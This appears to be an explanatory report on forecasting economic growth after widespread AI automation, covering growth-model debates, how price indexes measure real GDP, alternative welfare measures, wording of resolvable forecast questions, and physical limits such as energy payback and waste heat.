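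People may insist on buying some things from other people. Computers play better chess than any human, yet fans still pay to watch human tournaments. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that if a quarter of all tasks had to be done by humans for this reason and the elasticity of substitution were one third, automating the rest would still raise output eightfold. They also note that AI systems might come to own property and buy things for themselves. The models could then predict growth correctly even though their equations for human welfare were wrong.

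In Asterisk, the economist Matt Clancy imagines non-military arms races in which AI systems work for rival advertisers, political parties or companies in patent disputes, and their efforts largely cancel out. But rivalry could also push each side to reinvest more for fear of falling behind, so it is uncertain whether it would speed up or slow down growth.

### Without a balanced growth path

Economists usually solve a growth model by finding its balanced growth path and then studying small departures from it. On that path, capital settles at a fixed multiple of output:

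capital ÷ output = investment share ÷ (growth rate + depreciation rate)

With investment at 24% of output, growth at 2% and depreciation at 6%, capital settles at three times output. At 30% growth, with the same investment and depreciation, it would settle at only 0.67 times output. Under hyperbolic growth, neither the growth rate nor this ratio ever settles, so an approximation that holds near the balanced growth path can be far off. The forecaster has to work through the model year by year from today's data.

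Even when a balanced growth path exists, an economy may not follow it. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) describes a model in which a large stock of knowledge makes new ideas so hard to produce that innovation drops sharply. Knowledge then declines, ideas become easier to find, and innovation rises and overshoots. A forecaster with data only from an upswing could easily mistake it for the start of hyperbolic growth.

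Economists disagree even about the shape of past growth. The Foundation for American Innovation cites the economist Thomas Philippon, who finds that productivity has grown linearly, with rare changes of slope, rather than exponentially. If productivity rises each year by 1% of today's level, its path is almost identical to 1% compound growth for the first decade, but after a century it has doubled, while compound growth would have multiplied it by 2.7.

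### Erdil and Besiroglu's review

Erdil and Besiroglu assessed nine objections to the claim that AI able to replace human workers would cause explosive growth. For each, they judged how likely it was by itself to keep growth below 30%.

| Objection | How it would hold back growth | Likely to block explosive growth? |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Governments restrict the training or use of AI | Unlikely |
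| Scarce inputs | Land, energy or capital can't keep up | Unlikely |
| Slow automation | Hard tasks take decades longer than easy ones | Unlikely |
| Unreliable AI | People have to supervise too many tasks | Unlikely |
| Faulty statistics | Official output figures miss the growth | Unlikely |
| Harder research | Returns to research are too low | Very unlikely |
| Taste for human work | People refuse what machines make | Very unlikely |
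| Past technologies | Electricity and computers didn't speed up growth | Very unlikely |
| Physical limits | The laws of physics cap production | Very unlikely |

On regulation, they point to England, which banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers to keep its industrial technology at home. Smugglers got both out anyway, and Parliament had given up by the 1840s. On slow automation, they concede that even a 10,000-fold rise in output would average only 12% growth a year if it took 80 years. But they think the move from early to full automation could take at most about 30 to 40 years. Unreliable AI could block explosive growth if people had to keep doing a quarter of all tasks and those tasks were very hard to substitute for.

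Even odds can be reasonable when each objection is unlikely to be decisive, because several small risks add up. If the five "unlikely" objections each had a 20% chance of being decisive and the other four a 5% chance (invented figures), the chance that none was decisive would be only 27%, assuming all nine were independent. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the objections are not independent. For example, if AI turns out to be very good at solving problems, it will probably get around several bottlenecks at once. They settle on roughly even odds and call anything below 20% unreasonably low.

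The paper's introduction gives about even odds that widespread automation and then explosive growth will happen this century, while its later discussion gives about even odds of explosive growth if near-complete automation happens. If automation had an 80% chance, the second estimate would imply only a 40% chance overall. Epoch AI's summary of the review gives the odds as "slightly better than even". The later estimate is safer to quote, because the paper doesn't try to show that automation will come.

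Erdil and Besiroglu also warn against high confidence in their own result, because it applies growth models far outside the range where anyone has tested them. The same warning applies to several of the nine judgements, which rely on the same equations.

### Clancy and Besiroglu's debate

Clancy and Besiroglu debated the same question in Asterisk in 2023. Their threshold was growth at ten times the past century's rate, or about 20% a year per person, for at least a decade. Assuming AI that could do nearly all human work, Besiroglu put the chance of meeting it at 65% and Clancy at 10% to 20%.

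Clancy asked why past automation had not sped up growth. Suppose machines take over 1% of research tasks each year, and the researchers who did those tasks move to the remaining ones. If each task also needs 1% more hours every year because ideas are getting harder to find, the two effects cancel and growth stays at 2%. Growth becomes explosive only if automation gets much faster or eventually covers every task.

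Besiroglu replied that AI could do both. Earlier machines each took over a small part of production, and engineers had to reorganize factories around them, whereas a general AI could take over many tasks at once. Besiroglu also argued that tasks that are hard to automate would delay explosive growth rather than prevent it. Suppose machines take over 2% of today's tasks each year and become infinitely productive at them, everyone moves to the remaining work, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. Growth is 4% at the start, 8% when half the tasks remain and 40% when a tenth remain. Growth can therefore stay modest for decades and then explode, even if automation proceeds at a constant pace.

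Clancy mainly argued that many small obstacles would add up. Crops take time to grow, drug trials have to wait for diseases to progress, and many professions require a licence. Besiroglu thought researchers could shorten some of these delays, for example by launching dozens of rocket designs at once instead of one a year. Besiroglu also argued that a scarce material can hold back growth only if it is vital, hard to replace even with advanced technology, and impossible to produce in much larger amounts. This test is useful for any proposed bottleneck, but it doesn't address Clancy's point that many minor delays could matter together.

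They also disagreed about how far to trust models. Clancy accepted that the models point to faster growth but doubted that they can predict how much faster. Clancy also thought that if reasoning alone can't predict much about an unfamiliar future, a machine that is very good at reasoning may achieve less than people expect. Besiroglu ended by calling any probability between 25% and 75% reasonable. Distrust of the models supports a wide range like this one better than it supports 10%, which has to be justified by the obstacles themselves. Clancy suggested meeting again when output per person had tripled, which would take 55 years at 2% growth and six at 20%.

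### The first few doublings

A model that fails at infinity can still be accurate for the first few doublings. Ord points out that because hyperbolic growth is so fast towards the end, even a curve that holds only briefly can cover a very large rise.

The ceiling example shows roughly how much output can grow before such a model stops being valid. The equation without a ceiling stays within about 10% of the true growth rate until output reaches a tenth of the ceiling. That is a little over three doublings if the ceiling is 100 times today's output, and more than six if it is 1,000 times. Either amount of growth would transform the economy. But the example only covers errors from ignoring a ceiling, and wrong assumptions about saving, ownership or the returns to research can make the model inaccurate even during the first doubling.

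Some results hold however fast the economy grows. Next year's machines always equal this year's machines plus new ones minus those that wear out, and a society can't consume and invest more than it produces. Energy and matter are also limited, so no positive growth rate in energy use can last forever. In *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) calculate that the time until energy supplies run out is inversely proportional to the growth rate of demand. If demand grew by 15% a year instead of 3%, supplies would last about a fifth as long.

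The direction of an effect also often stays the same when a model's assumptions change. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) calculates how capable AI must be before society can share its benefits widely. A lower saving rate reduces the required capability both in the paper's simple version, where the saving rate is fixed, and when households choose how much to save. A forecaster can rely on the direction of an effect if it is the same in every reasonable version of the model, even if the size of the effect differs.

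### A validity checklist

Potlogea and Ho trust their GATE model only for qualitative conclusions, and their experience suggests two checks. One is to compare the model with the present. Adding obstacles to GATE cut its recommended AI investment for 2025 from 24% of world output to about 15%, still far above actual spending. The other is to look for adjustments that exist only to make the results look plausible. Potlogea and Ho acknowledge that each bottleneck added to make a model's results less extreme also makes it more likely that the modeller is choosing the answer.

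| What to check | How to check it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Ceilings | Add a ceiling at 20, 100 and 1,000 times today's output | The growth forecast changes greatly |
| Range of the data | Find the fastest growth in the data behind each parameter | The forecast is several times faster |
| Constants | Halve and double the returns to research and the depreciation rate, and vary the elasticity | Growth switches between fading and exploding |
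| Saving | Work out the investment share and return that the forecast requires | No large economy has come close to them |
| Ownership | Separate the owners of machines from everyone else | The forecast works only for an average household |
| Institutions | Allow for seizure, monopoly and wasteful rivalry | Growth falls below the threshold in question |
| Reference path | Run the model year by year from today's data | The results differ from the long-run solution |
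| The present | Run the model for a year that has already ended | It misses actual growth or investment by a wide margin |
| Adjustments | Remove each added obstacle in turn | The conclusion depends on one with no evidence behind it |

When a model fails a check, the forecaster should use its curve only up to the date when the failure starts to matter, and give a wide range after that. The failure doesn't make 2% growth more likely, because models that predict 2% after full automation assume many of the same elasticities, saving rules and institutions, and no one has tested those assumptions in a fully automated economy either.

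## Choosing what to measure when prices change fast

Growth models treat output as a single quantity, Y, but a real economy produces bread, haircuts and computing, and statisticians have to use prices to add them together. While prices move slowly, the choice of prices hardly matters. But if machines made some things almost free within a few years while others stayed scarce, the standard methods could give estimates of real GDP that differ by a factor of hundreds, and the same forecast could be right by one method and wrong by another.

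### How statisticians add apples and oranges

BEA's *Estimating Methods*, a handbook chapter from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, which calculates American GDP, explains the problem with fruit.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Apples | 10 at $0.20 | 20 at $0.25 |
| Oranges | 30 at $0.10 | 20 at $0.20 |
| Total spending | $5.00 | $9.00 |

Part of the rise in spending comes from higher prices. A statistician can remove that part by valuing both years' fruit at the same prices.

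- A fixed-base index uses one year's prices throughout. At year 1 prices the fruit is worth $5.00 and then $6.00, a rise of 20%. At year 2 prices it is worth $8.50 and then $9.00, a rise of 6%. Economists call these the Laspeyres and Paasche indexes.
- A Fisher index is the geometric mean of the two: √(1.200 × 1.059) = 1.127, a rise of 12.7%.
- A chained index measures growth between each pair of neighbouring years, using only those years' prices, and multiplies the results together. US real GDP has been a chained Fisher index since 1996.

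BEA stopped using fixed base-year prices partly because of computers. In *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data*, Whelan (2000) calculated that US growth in 1998 was 4.5% at 1995 prices, 6.5% at 1990 prices, 18.8% at 1980 prices and 37.4% at 1970 prices. Computing power was so expensive in 1970 that prices from that year give enormous weight to the computers of 1998. Growth measured at old prices can therefore be explosive in a year when nobody notices explosive growth.

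### A thousandfold rise in one good

In a hypothetical economy, people spend equal amounts on two goods, and the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5. Machines then raise the output of good 1 a thousandfold, while the output of good 2 does not change.

Buyers will take that much more of good 1 only if it becomes far cheaper. Its relative price changes by the quantity ratio raised to the power −1/σ, which is 1,000^−2 here, so it falls to a millionth of its old level. If both goods start with a quantity and a price of one, the four methods give:

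- **Old prices:** (1,000 + 1)/(1 + 1) = 500.5
- **New prices:** (0.001 + 1)/(0.000001 + 1) = 1.001
- **Fisher:** √(500.5 × 1.001) = 22.4
- **Continuous chaining:** 2/(1/1,000 + 1) = 1.998

Continuous chaining divides the change into tiny steps and weights each good's growth in each step by its share of spending at that moment. Good 1's share falls from a half to a thousandth, so most of its growth gets very little weight.

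| Method | Rise in output | Yearly growth if spread over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Old prices | 500 times | 86% |
| Fisher, comparing only the first and last years | 22 times | 36% |
| Continuous chaining | 2 times | 7% |
| New prices | 1.001 times | 0.01% |

Both answers are correct for the prices they use. At the old prices, a person would have needed 500 times the original budget to buy the new output, although nobody with that much money would have chosen that mixture. At the new prices, the old basket costs only 0.1% less than the new one, because the extra 999 units of good 1 are almost free. The Fisher index gives both sets of prices equal weight, which is a sensible compromise when the two answers are close but not when they are 500 and 1.

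Continuous chaining measures the gain to buyers, who would be just as satisfied with twice as much of both goods. It does so only because everyone in the example has the same tastes and divides spending in the same proportions whether rich or poor.

Statistical agencies chain their indexes at intervals. If the change took ten years at a steady pace, a Fisher index chained yearly would rise 2.1-fold. It would rise 5.7-fold if the change took two years, and 22-fold if it all happened between one year and the next. A faster transition can therefore produce higher measured growth from the same physical change.

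A forecast of "GDP up tenfold" is therefore incomplete without the method used to measure GDP. At old prices, this economy's GDP passes ten times its initial level once the output of good 1 has risen 19-fold. With continuous chaining, GDP can't double, however much of good 1 the machines make.

### New goods can slow measured growth

New products make the problem worse. In *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* (2025), Philip Trammell describes an economy that at first makes only good 1, and makes 2% more of it each year. People value each extra unit less than the one before. Full automation then arrives along with a new good 2, and people value each extra unit of good 2 as much as the one before.

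For 14 years, productivity in both goods grows by 30% a year. People put all the extra capacity into good 2, and GDP also grows by 30% a year. After that, machines double the output of good 1 every year but can't make any more of good 2. Good 1 is now one 67th of spending, so GDP grows by 100% ÷ 67, or 1.5% a year. Without good 2, GDP would be growing by 100% a year, even though people would be worse off.

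This resembles Baumol's cost disease, but it doesn't require any task that only people can do. Jess Riedel, commenting on the post, argued that the result comes from assumptions about what people want rather than from automation, so past growth should still be a reasonable guide. Trammell replied that the technology behind full automation could also change which goods exist and how fast each improves. This is plausible, but the new goods could equally be ones that machines improve unusually fast, which would raise measured growth.

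Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, shows that real GDP can depend on the order of events. Suppose food output grows by 5% a year, and someone invents string quartets, whose output grows by 1% a year. As spending shifts to quartets, GDP growth falls towards 1%. If the quartets later disappear, GDP falls and ends up lower than in a world that never had quartets, although both worlds have the same amount of food.

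Trammell's personal judgement is that there are even odds that real GDP growth will never exceed about ten times its present rate. This is partly because Trammell sees a one-in-three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural beaches or historical artifacts, will permanently limit GDP. Even if machines automate everything, Trammell's range for peak growth is enormous, with a one-in-four chance that it will be at least a trillion times today's rate. The argument therefore supports a wide forecast of GDP more than a low one.

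Steady GDP growth can also overstate physical growth. *Non-exponential growth theory* (2024) models an economy in which firms introduce a constant number of new goods each year. In that economy, measured GDP can keep growing at a positive rate even though the quantity, quality and variety of goods don't grow exponentially.

### Quality, free services and AI in the national accounts

When a product improves, statisticians have to decide how much of its price is for the improvement. One approach, the hedonic method, estimates what buyers pay for each feature, such as a computer's speed. If a new computer costs the same as last year's but has features worth twice as much, its quality-adjusted price has halved, and it counts as two of the old ones.

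These adjustments can greatly change a long-run comparison. City Journal's *Yes, GDP Is Flawed, but in Which Direction?* describes research on American consumer goods between 1900 and 1990. Consumption rose 10.3-fold by the existing price indexes, or 2.6% a year, and 39-fold after a new adjustment for quality, or 4.2% a year.

Free services are harder to measure because they have no price to adjust. *GDP-B* (Collis, Diewert and colleagues, 2025) extends GDP to include the benefits of new and free goods, and estimates the value of Facebook and smartphone cameras through experiments in which people make choices with real consequences. Omitting free goods seems to have had little effect on measured growth so far. Nakamura, Samuels and Soloveichik estimated in 2017 that counting free content would have added about 0.03 percentage points a year to US growth from 1995 to 2014. The effect could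 become much larger if AI provided free medical advice or teaching that people now pay for, because GDP could then fall even as people received more of both.

AI barely appears as a category in official statistics. Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2026), in *Measuring AI’s direct contribution to US GDP*, point out that BEA's detailed tables distinguish three types of powered circular saw blade for woodworking but have no product category that covers only AI. They propose a satellite account, a separate set of tables that would pick out AI's share of chips, software, computer services and research. This account would need price data that no agency collects yet. BEA's director, Arora (2026), promised experimental statistics on the size of the American AI economy before the end of the year.

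The choice of index already matters for AI. Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026) describes work by Anton Korinek and Patrick McKelvey, who estimate spending on AI computing at about $250 billion a year, or roughly 0.8% of US GDP. After adjusting for better chips and algorithms, they find that AI output grew by more than 2,500% in 2025.

Suppose AI's share of spending was 0.8% in both years and the rest of the economy did not grow. AI would have raised GDP by 20% at old prices, 10% by a Fisher index, 2.6% with continuous chaining and 0.8% at new prices. This is only an illustration, but it shows how a small sector can dominate a growth rate if the quality of its output improves fast enough.

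### Machines that make things for other machines

GDP counts only final products, so it leaves out electricity that a firm uses to make robots. But a new power station counts as investment, even if it will only ever supply robot factories. GDP also includes machines that merely replace worn-out ones, whereas net domestic product subtracts them.

In an automated economy these distinctions could matter a great deal. The table gives an invented example with constant prices.

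| | Before | Ten years later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption | 80 | 88 | 1.1 times |
| Investment | 20 | 912 | 46 times |
| GDP | 100 | 1,000 | 10 times |
| Worn-out capital | 15 | 500 | 33 times |
| Net domestic product | 85 | 500 | 5.9 times |

Suppose GDP has risen tenfold, but people consume only 10% more. They may consume much more later, since the new factories could switch to consumer goods, but they may not if the factories keep building machines or weapons.

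### When GDP and welfare separate

GDP can understate gains in welfare because it leaves out longer lives, more leisure and most of the benefit of new inventions. Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, try to capture all of these through the amount people will pay to avoid a small risk of death. The US Department of Transportation's current value for a statistical life is $13.7 million, which means that avoiding a one-in-100,000 risk is worth $137. People with better lives ahead of them should pay more, but so should people who have more money to spare. To separate the two, Trammell and Jones use interest rates:

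growth of lifetime welfare = growth of the value of life + ρ − interest rate

Here ρ is impatience, as in the earlier saving formulas. For 1940 to 2024, one version of the calculation gives 6.0% + 1.0% − 4.7% = 2.3% a year. They conclude that lifetime welfare may have risen more than fivefold since 1940, whereas conventional methods give roughly a doubling.

The method is too unreliable to settle a forecast. If the right interest rate is four percentage points above the rate on short-term government debt, the method implies that welfare has fallen by more than half since 1940. In the version that gives 2.3%, Trammell and Jones also find that welfare fell by 0.5% a year from 1980 to 2024, which is hard to believe.

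GDP can also grow quickly while most people gain little. Suppose nine people have incomes of $50,000 and a tenth, who owns the machines, has $550,000. If the owner's income rises to $9.55 million and nothing else changes, total income rises tenfold and the median stays at $50,000. Price indexes don't correct for this, because they weight goods by spending, and the owner's purchases count for more as income becomes concentrated.

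### What to use beside GDP

Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, list indicators ranging from computing and energy to the labour share, and argue that welfare is the final aim. The table compares five candidate measures. Its last column is a judgement about the next 10 to 20 years.

| Measure | What it captures | How it can mislead | Will it still be published? |
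|---|---|---|---|
| Energy use | Physical scale of industry | Efficiency hides growth, and waste looks like growth | Very likely, because suppliers meter and bill it |
| Computing capacity | Potential amount of machine thinking | Ignores better software and idle chips | Uncertain, because firms and governments may keep it secret |
| Robot numbers | Spread of automation to physical work | Counts a toy and a skilled machine alike | Probably, but definitions will change |
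| Median consumption | Living standards of a typical household | Needs a price index and omits free services | Probably, but surveys are slow and people may stop answering |
| Life expectancy | Health and safety across the population | Changes slowly and doesn't measure quality of life | Very likely, because governments register deaths |

Physical measures don't depend on prices, but they can still fail to track the change we care about. Riedel gives a 1949 price of about $1,000 per transistor. At that price, one year's production today would be worth several billion times actual world output. Transistor counts have grown enormously, but daily life has not changed by anything like that factor. Trammell recommends energy for measuring how fast civilization uses up physical resources, and accepts real GDP as a reasonable measure of how fast the world seems to be changing.

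Forecasting several measures together works best. If energy use and GDP rise tenfold while median consumption stays flat, most of the new output is going into more machines or to a few owners. The growth statistics are probably missing a large improvement if median consumption and life expectancy rise quickly while GDP grows by 4%.

### Writing a question that someone can still resolve

Trammell suggests that legislators could agree in advance on policies that start only when an indicator passes a set threshold, such as a basic income that begins once capital's share of income exceeds 80%. If the indicator were badly chosen, such a law would take effect too early or never. The following procedure works for laws and bets as well as for forecasts.

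1. Decide what the answer is for. Energy use suits a question about industrial power, and median consumption suits one about living standards.

2. Name the exact series, its publisher, the country and the unit. For output per person, state that only humans count, as the bet on 15% growth does.

3. State the price method. "Real GDP" should become "real GDP in chained dollars" or "output valued at 2026 prices". To ask about one sector's share, use current dollars, because chained components don't add up to the total. Whelan shows that subtracting computers from chained GDP makes the rest of the economy seem to have grown much too slowly in the late 1990s.

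4. Give a starting level, a threshold and a date. A level such as "four times 2026" is safer than a yearly growth rate, which one strange year can distort.

5. Say which release counts and what happens if definitions change. They will change soon. The 2025 revision of the world standard for national accounts covers data and AI systems as new types of asset, according to the UN Statistics Division, and Finance Middle East reports that countries are due to adopt the revision by 2029 or 2030. By the estimates in BEA's *Toward Economics Statistics On*, counting firms' own data as an asset adds 0.07 percentage points a year to past US growth. The starting level and the final level should therefore come from the same release.

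6. Name substitutes in case the series ends, and a panel to decide if all of them end. Cancelling the question instead would bias the forecast towards ordinary futures. Suppose fast growth has a 10% chance, and the series would end in half of those cases but in no others. If an ended series cancels the question, an honest forecaster should answer about 5%.

7. Test the wording on the two-good economy and on the tenfold rise in GDP with flat consumption. If two careful readers would resolve either case differently, rewrite the question.

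A fully specified question might read: "Will US real GDP per human resident in 2036 be at least four times its 2026 level? Both years' figures will come from the chained-dollar series in the first BEA release that covers all of 2036. If BEA has stopped publishing the series, they will come from the OECD's closest equivalent. If neither exists by the end of 2038, a panel of three economists named today will estimate the answer by the method BEA used in 2026." Two companion questions, with the same dates and similar fallbacks, could cover whether US energy use and median household consumption have each at least doubled.

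## Forecasting the economy ten years after the transition

No single growth model is reliable enough to forecast the decade after machines take over most work. A forecaster can still set a starting date, use physics to set outer limits, and spread the probability over several kinds of future. Unless a source is given, the probabilities in this section are illustrative, and readers should replace them with their own.

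### Fixing year zero

Forecasting the economy ten years after the transition requires a date for the transition. One usable definition of year zero is the first year in which machines can do 90% of the work that people were paid for in 2026, weighted by 2026 wages, more cheaply than people can. A panel could check this every year by drawing 500 tasks at random from an official list of occupations, in proportion to wages, and judging whether a firm could have each one done by machine for less. The margin of error would be about three percentage points.

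This definition concerns what machines can do, so the forecast decade includes the time firms take to adopt them. Defining year zero by fast growth would be circular, because it would rule out a world in which machines can do the work but growth stays slow. The panel should also announce the date before anyone knows how the decade turned out, because if output doubles every year, moving year zero by two years changes output at the end of the decade by a factor of four.

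The date of year zero is a separate question. Someone who gives year zero a 50% chance of arriving by 2040 can't give more than a 50% chance to any outcome that requires ten years of automated growth by 2050. The examples below assume that output in year zero is about the same as today. Output here means physical output, with energy use as a rough guide, because GDP depends too much on the choice of prices.

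### Counting doublings

Over ten years, small differences in a growth rate become very large differences in output. Doublings are easier to compare.

| Doublings in ten years | Output (multiples of today's) | Average annual growth | Years needed at 2% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7% | 35 |
| 3 | 8 | 23% | 105 |
| 6 | 64 | 52% | 210 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 100% | 350 |

Growth of 30% a year, the threshold for explosive growth, gives 3.8 doublings in a decade.

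Binder's simulation of the transition is a reasonable starting point for the forecast. With building delays included, energy output took 4.3 years to double the first time and 2.3 years the second. If later doublings also take 2.3 years, output doubles 3.5 times in the decade. This calculation assumes technology does not improve, and better technology would shorten the later doublings.

*The Industrial Explosion* estimates by how much, based on how fast costs have fallen in other industries as production grew. If the cost of making robots halves, their growth rate doubles. In the economy as a whole, costs have halved with about every three doublings of production, and the authors expect robot costs to halve with every one to five. The table applies this to Binder's path from the third doubling onwards.

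| Doublings of output before the growth rate doubles | Doublings in ten years | Output (multiples of today's) |
|---|---|---|
| Never (fixed technology) | 3.5 | 11 |
| 5 | 3.8 | 14 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 17 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 27 |
| 1 | Infinitely many by year 8.9 | Infinite |

Most of the range makes little difference to a ten-year forecast, because the slow first doubling takes up so much of the decade. But at the fast end the equation reaches infinity within that time, so the forecaster has to look for limits on growth that the equation leaves out.

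### How quickly energy equipment can repay its own energy

One limit on speed comes from the energy needed to build energy equipment. The energy payback time is how long a system takes to produce as much energy as went into making it. A solar panel that took 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day has a payback time of ten days. If all its energy goes into making more panels, then

growth rate ≤ 1/payback time

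so the number of panels can't double in less than about 0.7 payback times, or seven days in this example. An economy that runs on these panels can't keep growing faster than that, even if everything else is free.

Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* calculates payback times for today's industries, assuming robot labour and plants that run day and night. Solar electricity takes 1.6 years, while machine tools and steel each take less than a month. Binder then designs a solar power system for rapid reproduction. It replaces today's panels, which have to survive outdoors for 25 years, with thin plastic film that lasts one year, and it stores power for the night in iron-air batteries. Including 1,000 kilometres of power lines, the system generates as much energy as was used to build it in about ten days. If its materials were made with the thermodynamic minimum of energy, this would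 take about three days.

The factories that make the panels also take energy to build. An aluminium smelter has to run for 16 days before the energy passing through it equals the energy used to build it, and a power electronics factory for 151 days. In an economy that doubles every two weeks, the average factory is less than three weeks old, so the energy used to build it is spread over very few products. Including this energy raises the minimum doubling time from 7 days to 13, and including construction time raises it to 16. Across four designs, the minimum stays between about ten days and a month, even if materials wait twelve days at every step of the supply chain.

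This is a bound on the energy sector, not a forecast for the economy. Some of the components have never been made at scale, and Binder says that robots and chips could be harder to speed up than power. Even with today's technology, free energy would raise the maximum growth rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth.

Living things show that complicated machinery can reproduce quickly. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, note that fruit flies have brains, limbs and digestion, yet can double their total mass in less than a week. Duckweed takes less than two days, and one species of bacterium less than ten minutes. *The Industrial Explosion* uses a more cautious comparison, rats, which take about six weeks.

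These examples prove that physics allows a doubling time of weeks for something as intricate as a fly. They are weaker evidence about industry, because a fruit fly starts with sugar and protein that other organisms have already made, whereas a robot economy has to start with ore. Binder adds that even the fastest algae can't generate electricity or move energy over long distances.

If the economy doubled every six weeks, it would double 87 times in ten years, but it would run out of ways to dispose of its waste heat long before then.

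### Waste heat

Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat. The world uses about 20 terawatts, or 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. Ten doublings of energy use would raise this to about 20,000 terawatts, or 39 watts per square metre, whereas doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere traps roughly 4 watts per square metre.

| Doublings of energy use | Terawatts | Heat per square metre | Compared with a doubling of carbon dioxide |
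|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.04 watts | A hundredth |
| 3 | 160 | 0.3 watts | A twelfth |
| 6 | 1,280 | 2.5 watts | Almost two thirds |
| 7 | 2,560 | 5 watts | A little more |
| 10 | 20,000 | 39 watts | Ten times |

*Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* (Abbot and Malani, 2025) uses a simple radiation formula from earlier work that gives about 10°C of warming for 39 watts per square metre. The formula leaves out the extra water vapour in warmer air, which would add a great deal of warming. The oceans would delay the warming, but not for long, because 39 watts per square metre is enough to heat the top 100 metres of water by about 3°C in a year.

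The worst case is a runaway greenhouse, in which the oceans evaporate. Abbot and Malani report that this happens in climate models once sunlight increases by a threshold amount, which ranges from 10% to more than 21% across models. That is equivalent to about 24 to 50 watts per square metre, which energy use would reach after 9.3 to 10.3 doublings. Ten doublings is therefore close to an absolute limit for industry on Earth if its energy comes from nuclear power or fuels, and seven doublings would already cause a serious climate problem.

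This limit is remote at ordinary growth rates. Abbot and Malani calculate that energy use growing at 2.3% a year would take around 300 years to reach it. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, find that a planet could become uninhabitable in under 1,000 years at 1% annual growth. If energy use doubled every year, it would reach the limit in ten years. There would be little warning, because three years earlier energy use would still be only an eighth of the limit.

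### Efficiency, sunlight and space

Using energy more efficiently would let output grow further within the heat limit, but efficiency usually improves slowly. World output per unit of energy rose by 1.2% a year between 1965 and 2020, according to Abbot and Malani. Ten years at that rate adds 13% to output, about a sixth of a doubling. Even if efficiency improved ten times faster, it would add only 1.6 doublings over the decade.

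The scope for improvement also varies widely between products. The best iron and aluminium plants already use about twice the minimum energy that thermodynamics allows, while computing is much further from its limits. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* that chips could do about 200 times as much computation per unit of energy with the current kind of technology, and perhaps a few million times as much at the physical limit for ordinary computing. An economy could therefore grow much further if it mostly produced thought rather than buildings.

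Solar power on Earth only partly avoids the waste heat problem. Sunlight would have warmed the ground anyway, so, as Balbi and Lingam explain, panels add heat only to the extent that they reflect less light than the surface they cover. That can still be a lot. Suppose desert sand reflects 35% of sunlight, a panel reflects 10%, and sunlight averages 200 watts per square metre. Each square metre of panel then absorbs an extra 50 watts and might deliver 40 watts of electricity, which is 1.25 watts of added heat per watt of electricity. Nuclear power adds about 3 watts per watt, 1 where the electricity is used and about 2 at the plant. Panels floating on dark ocean would add almost no heat.

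But solar power needs space. Binder estimates that his design could supply 6,000 terawatts if it covered all the land on Earth, which is 8.2 doublings from today. Ten doublings would require covering most of the oceans as well. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill put the ceiling higher, at about 3,000 times today's energy use. According to *Macroeconomic dynamics in a finite world based on thermodynamic potential*, about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the Earth, so reaching their ceiling would require turning half of it into useful energy.

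By the figures in Binder's post, the panels would use up all identified copper resources once they covered a little over a quarter of the land, about 6.4 doublings from today. Binder places the constraint later, after panels have covered most of the land. Poorer ores or a design with less copper could delay the shortage.

Governments could also block some sunlight to make room for industrial heat. Offsetting 39 watts per square metre would require blocking about 16% of sunlight, which would severely affect crops and ecosystems. Blocking all of it would let industrial heat double fewer than three more times.

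Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimate that solar power in space could supply another billion times as much energy as the Earth could. Heat from factories in space would not reach the Earth, but energy beamed down for use on the surface would still warm it. However, an industry in space would start from almost nothing. If it began at a millionth of the size of today's economy and doubled every six months, it would take ten years to match today's economy. It could then quickly overtake the Earth's economy, but this would happen mostly in the following decade.

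Physical limits allow the economy to double about six times in the ten years after the transition before heat and copper become serious problems, and about ten times with drastic changes to the planet. More doublings would require an early start in space or an economy made up largely of computing.

### Five regimes

Anything from no growth to about ten doublings is physically possible. Most of the disagreement is about which of several processes would dominate, and there are serious arguments for each.

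Bottlenecks could stall growth soon after year zero. By definition, people still do a tenth of the old work better or more cheaply than machines. If that work is essential and everyone else can switch to it, output can rise tenfold, or 3.3 doublings, before workers run short. If only one displaced worker in ten can do it, output doesn't quite double. Clancy, who asked why past automation had not sped up growth, also notes in Asterisk that economists don't credit the rapid growth of the Asian tigers to a sudden influx of intelligence. But growth would stall for ten years only if machines that could already do 90% of the work made little progress on the rest.

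Binder's tables describe steady but much faster growth, with the economy doubling around three or four times in the decade. Better technology would speed up growth, while poorer ores and a switch from fossil fuels to solar power would slow it down, and these effects could roughly cancel out. Steady growth is most plausible in the first few years, because Binder expects the assumption of fixed technology to fail within a few doublings, once AI minds vastly outnumber human ones.

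If the improvements have the larger effect, growth is hyperbolic until it reaches a ceiling. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect industrial growth to accelerate until natural resources become scarce, though heat or some slow-growing component could stop it first. Total growth over the decade would then depend more on the height of the ceiling than on the speed of growth, because an economy that doubled every month would reach a ceiling ten doublings away in ten months.

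People might also choose to limit growth through bans, safety rules or a cap on heat, or by spending rather than reinvesting. A commenter on Binder's *AI Industrial Takeoff Part 1* thought endless doubling would come more naturally to a ruler who filled the solar system with statues of himself than to ordinary consumers. MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast applies only if people don't collectively agree to slow down. The main argument that restraint wouldn't last is rivalry between countries. Each country would know that if output doubles every year, a rival that starts two years earlier will have four times its production.

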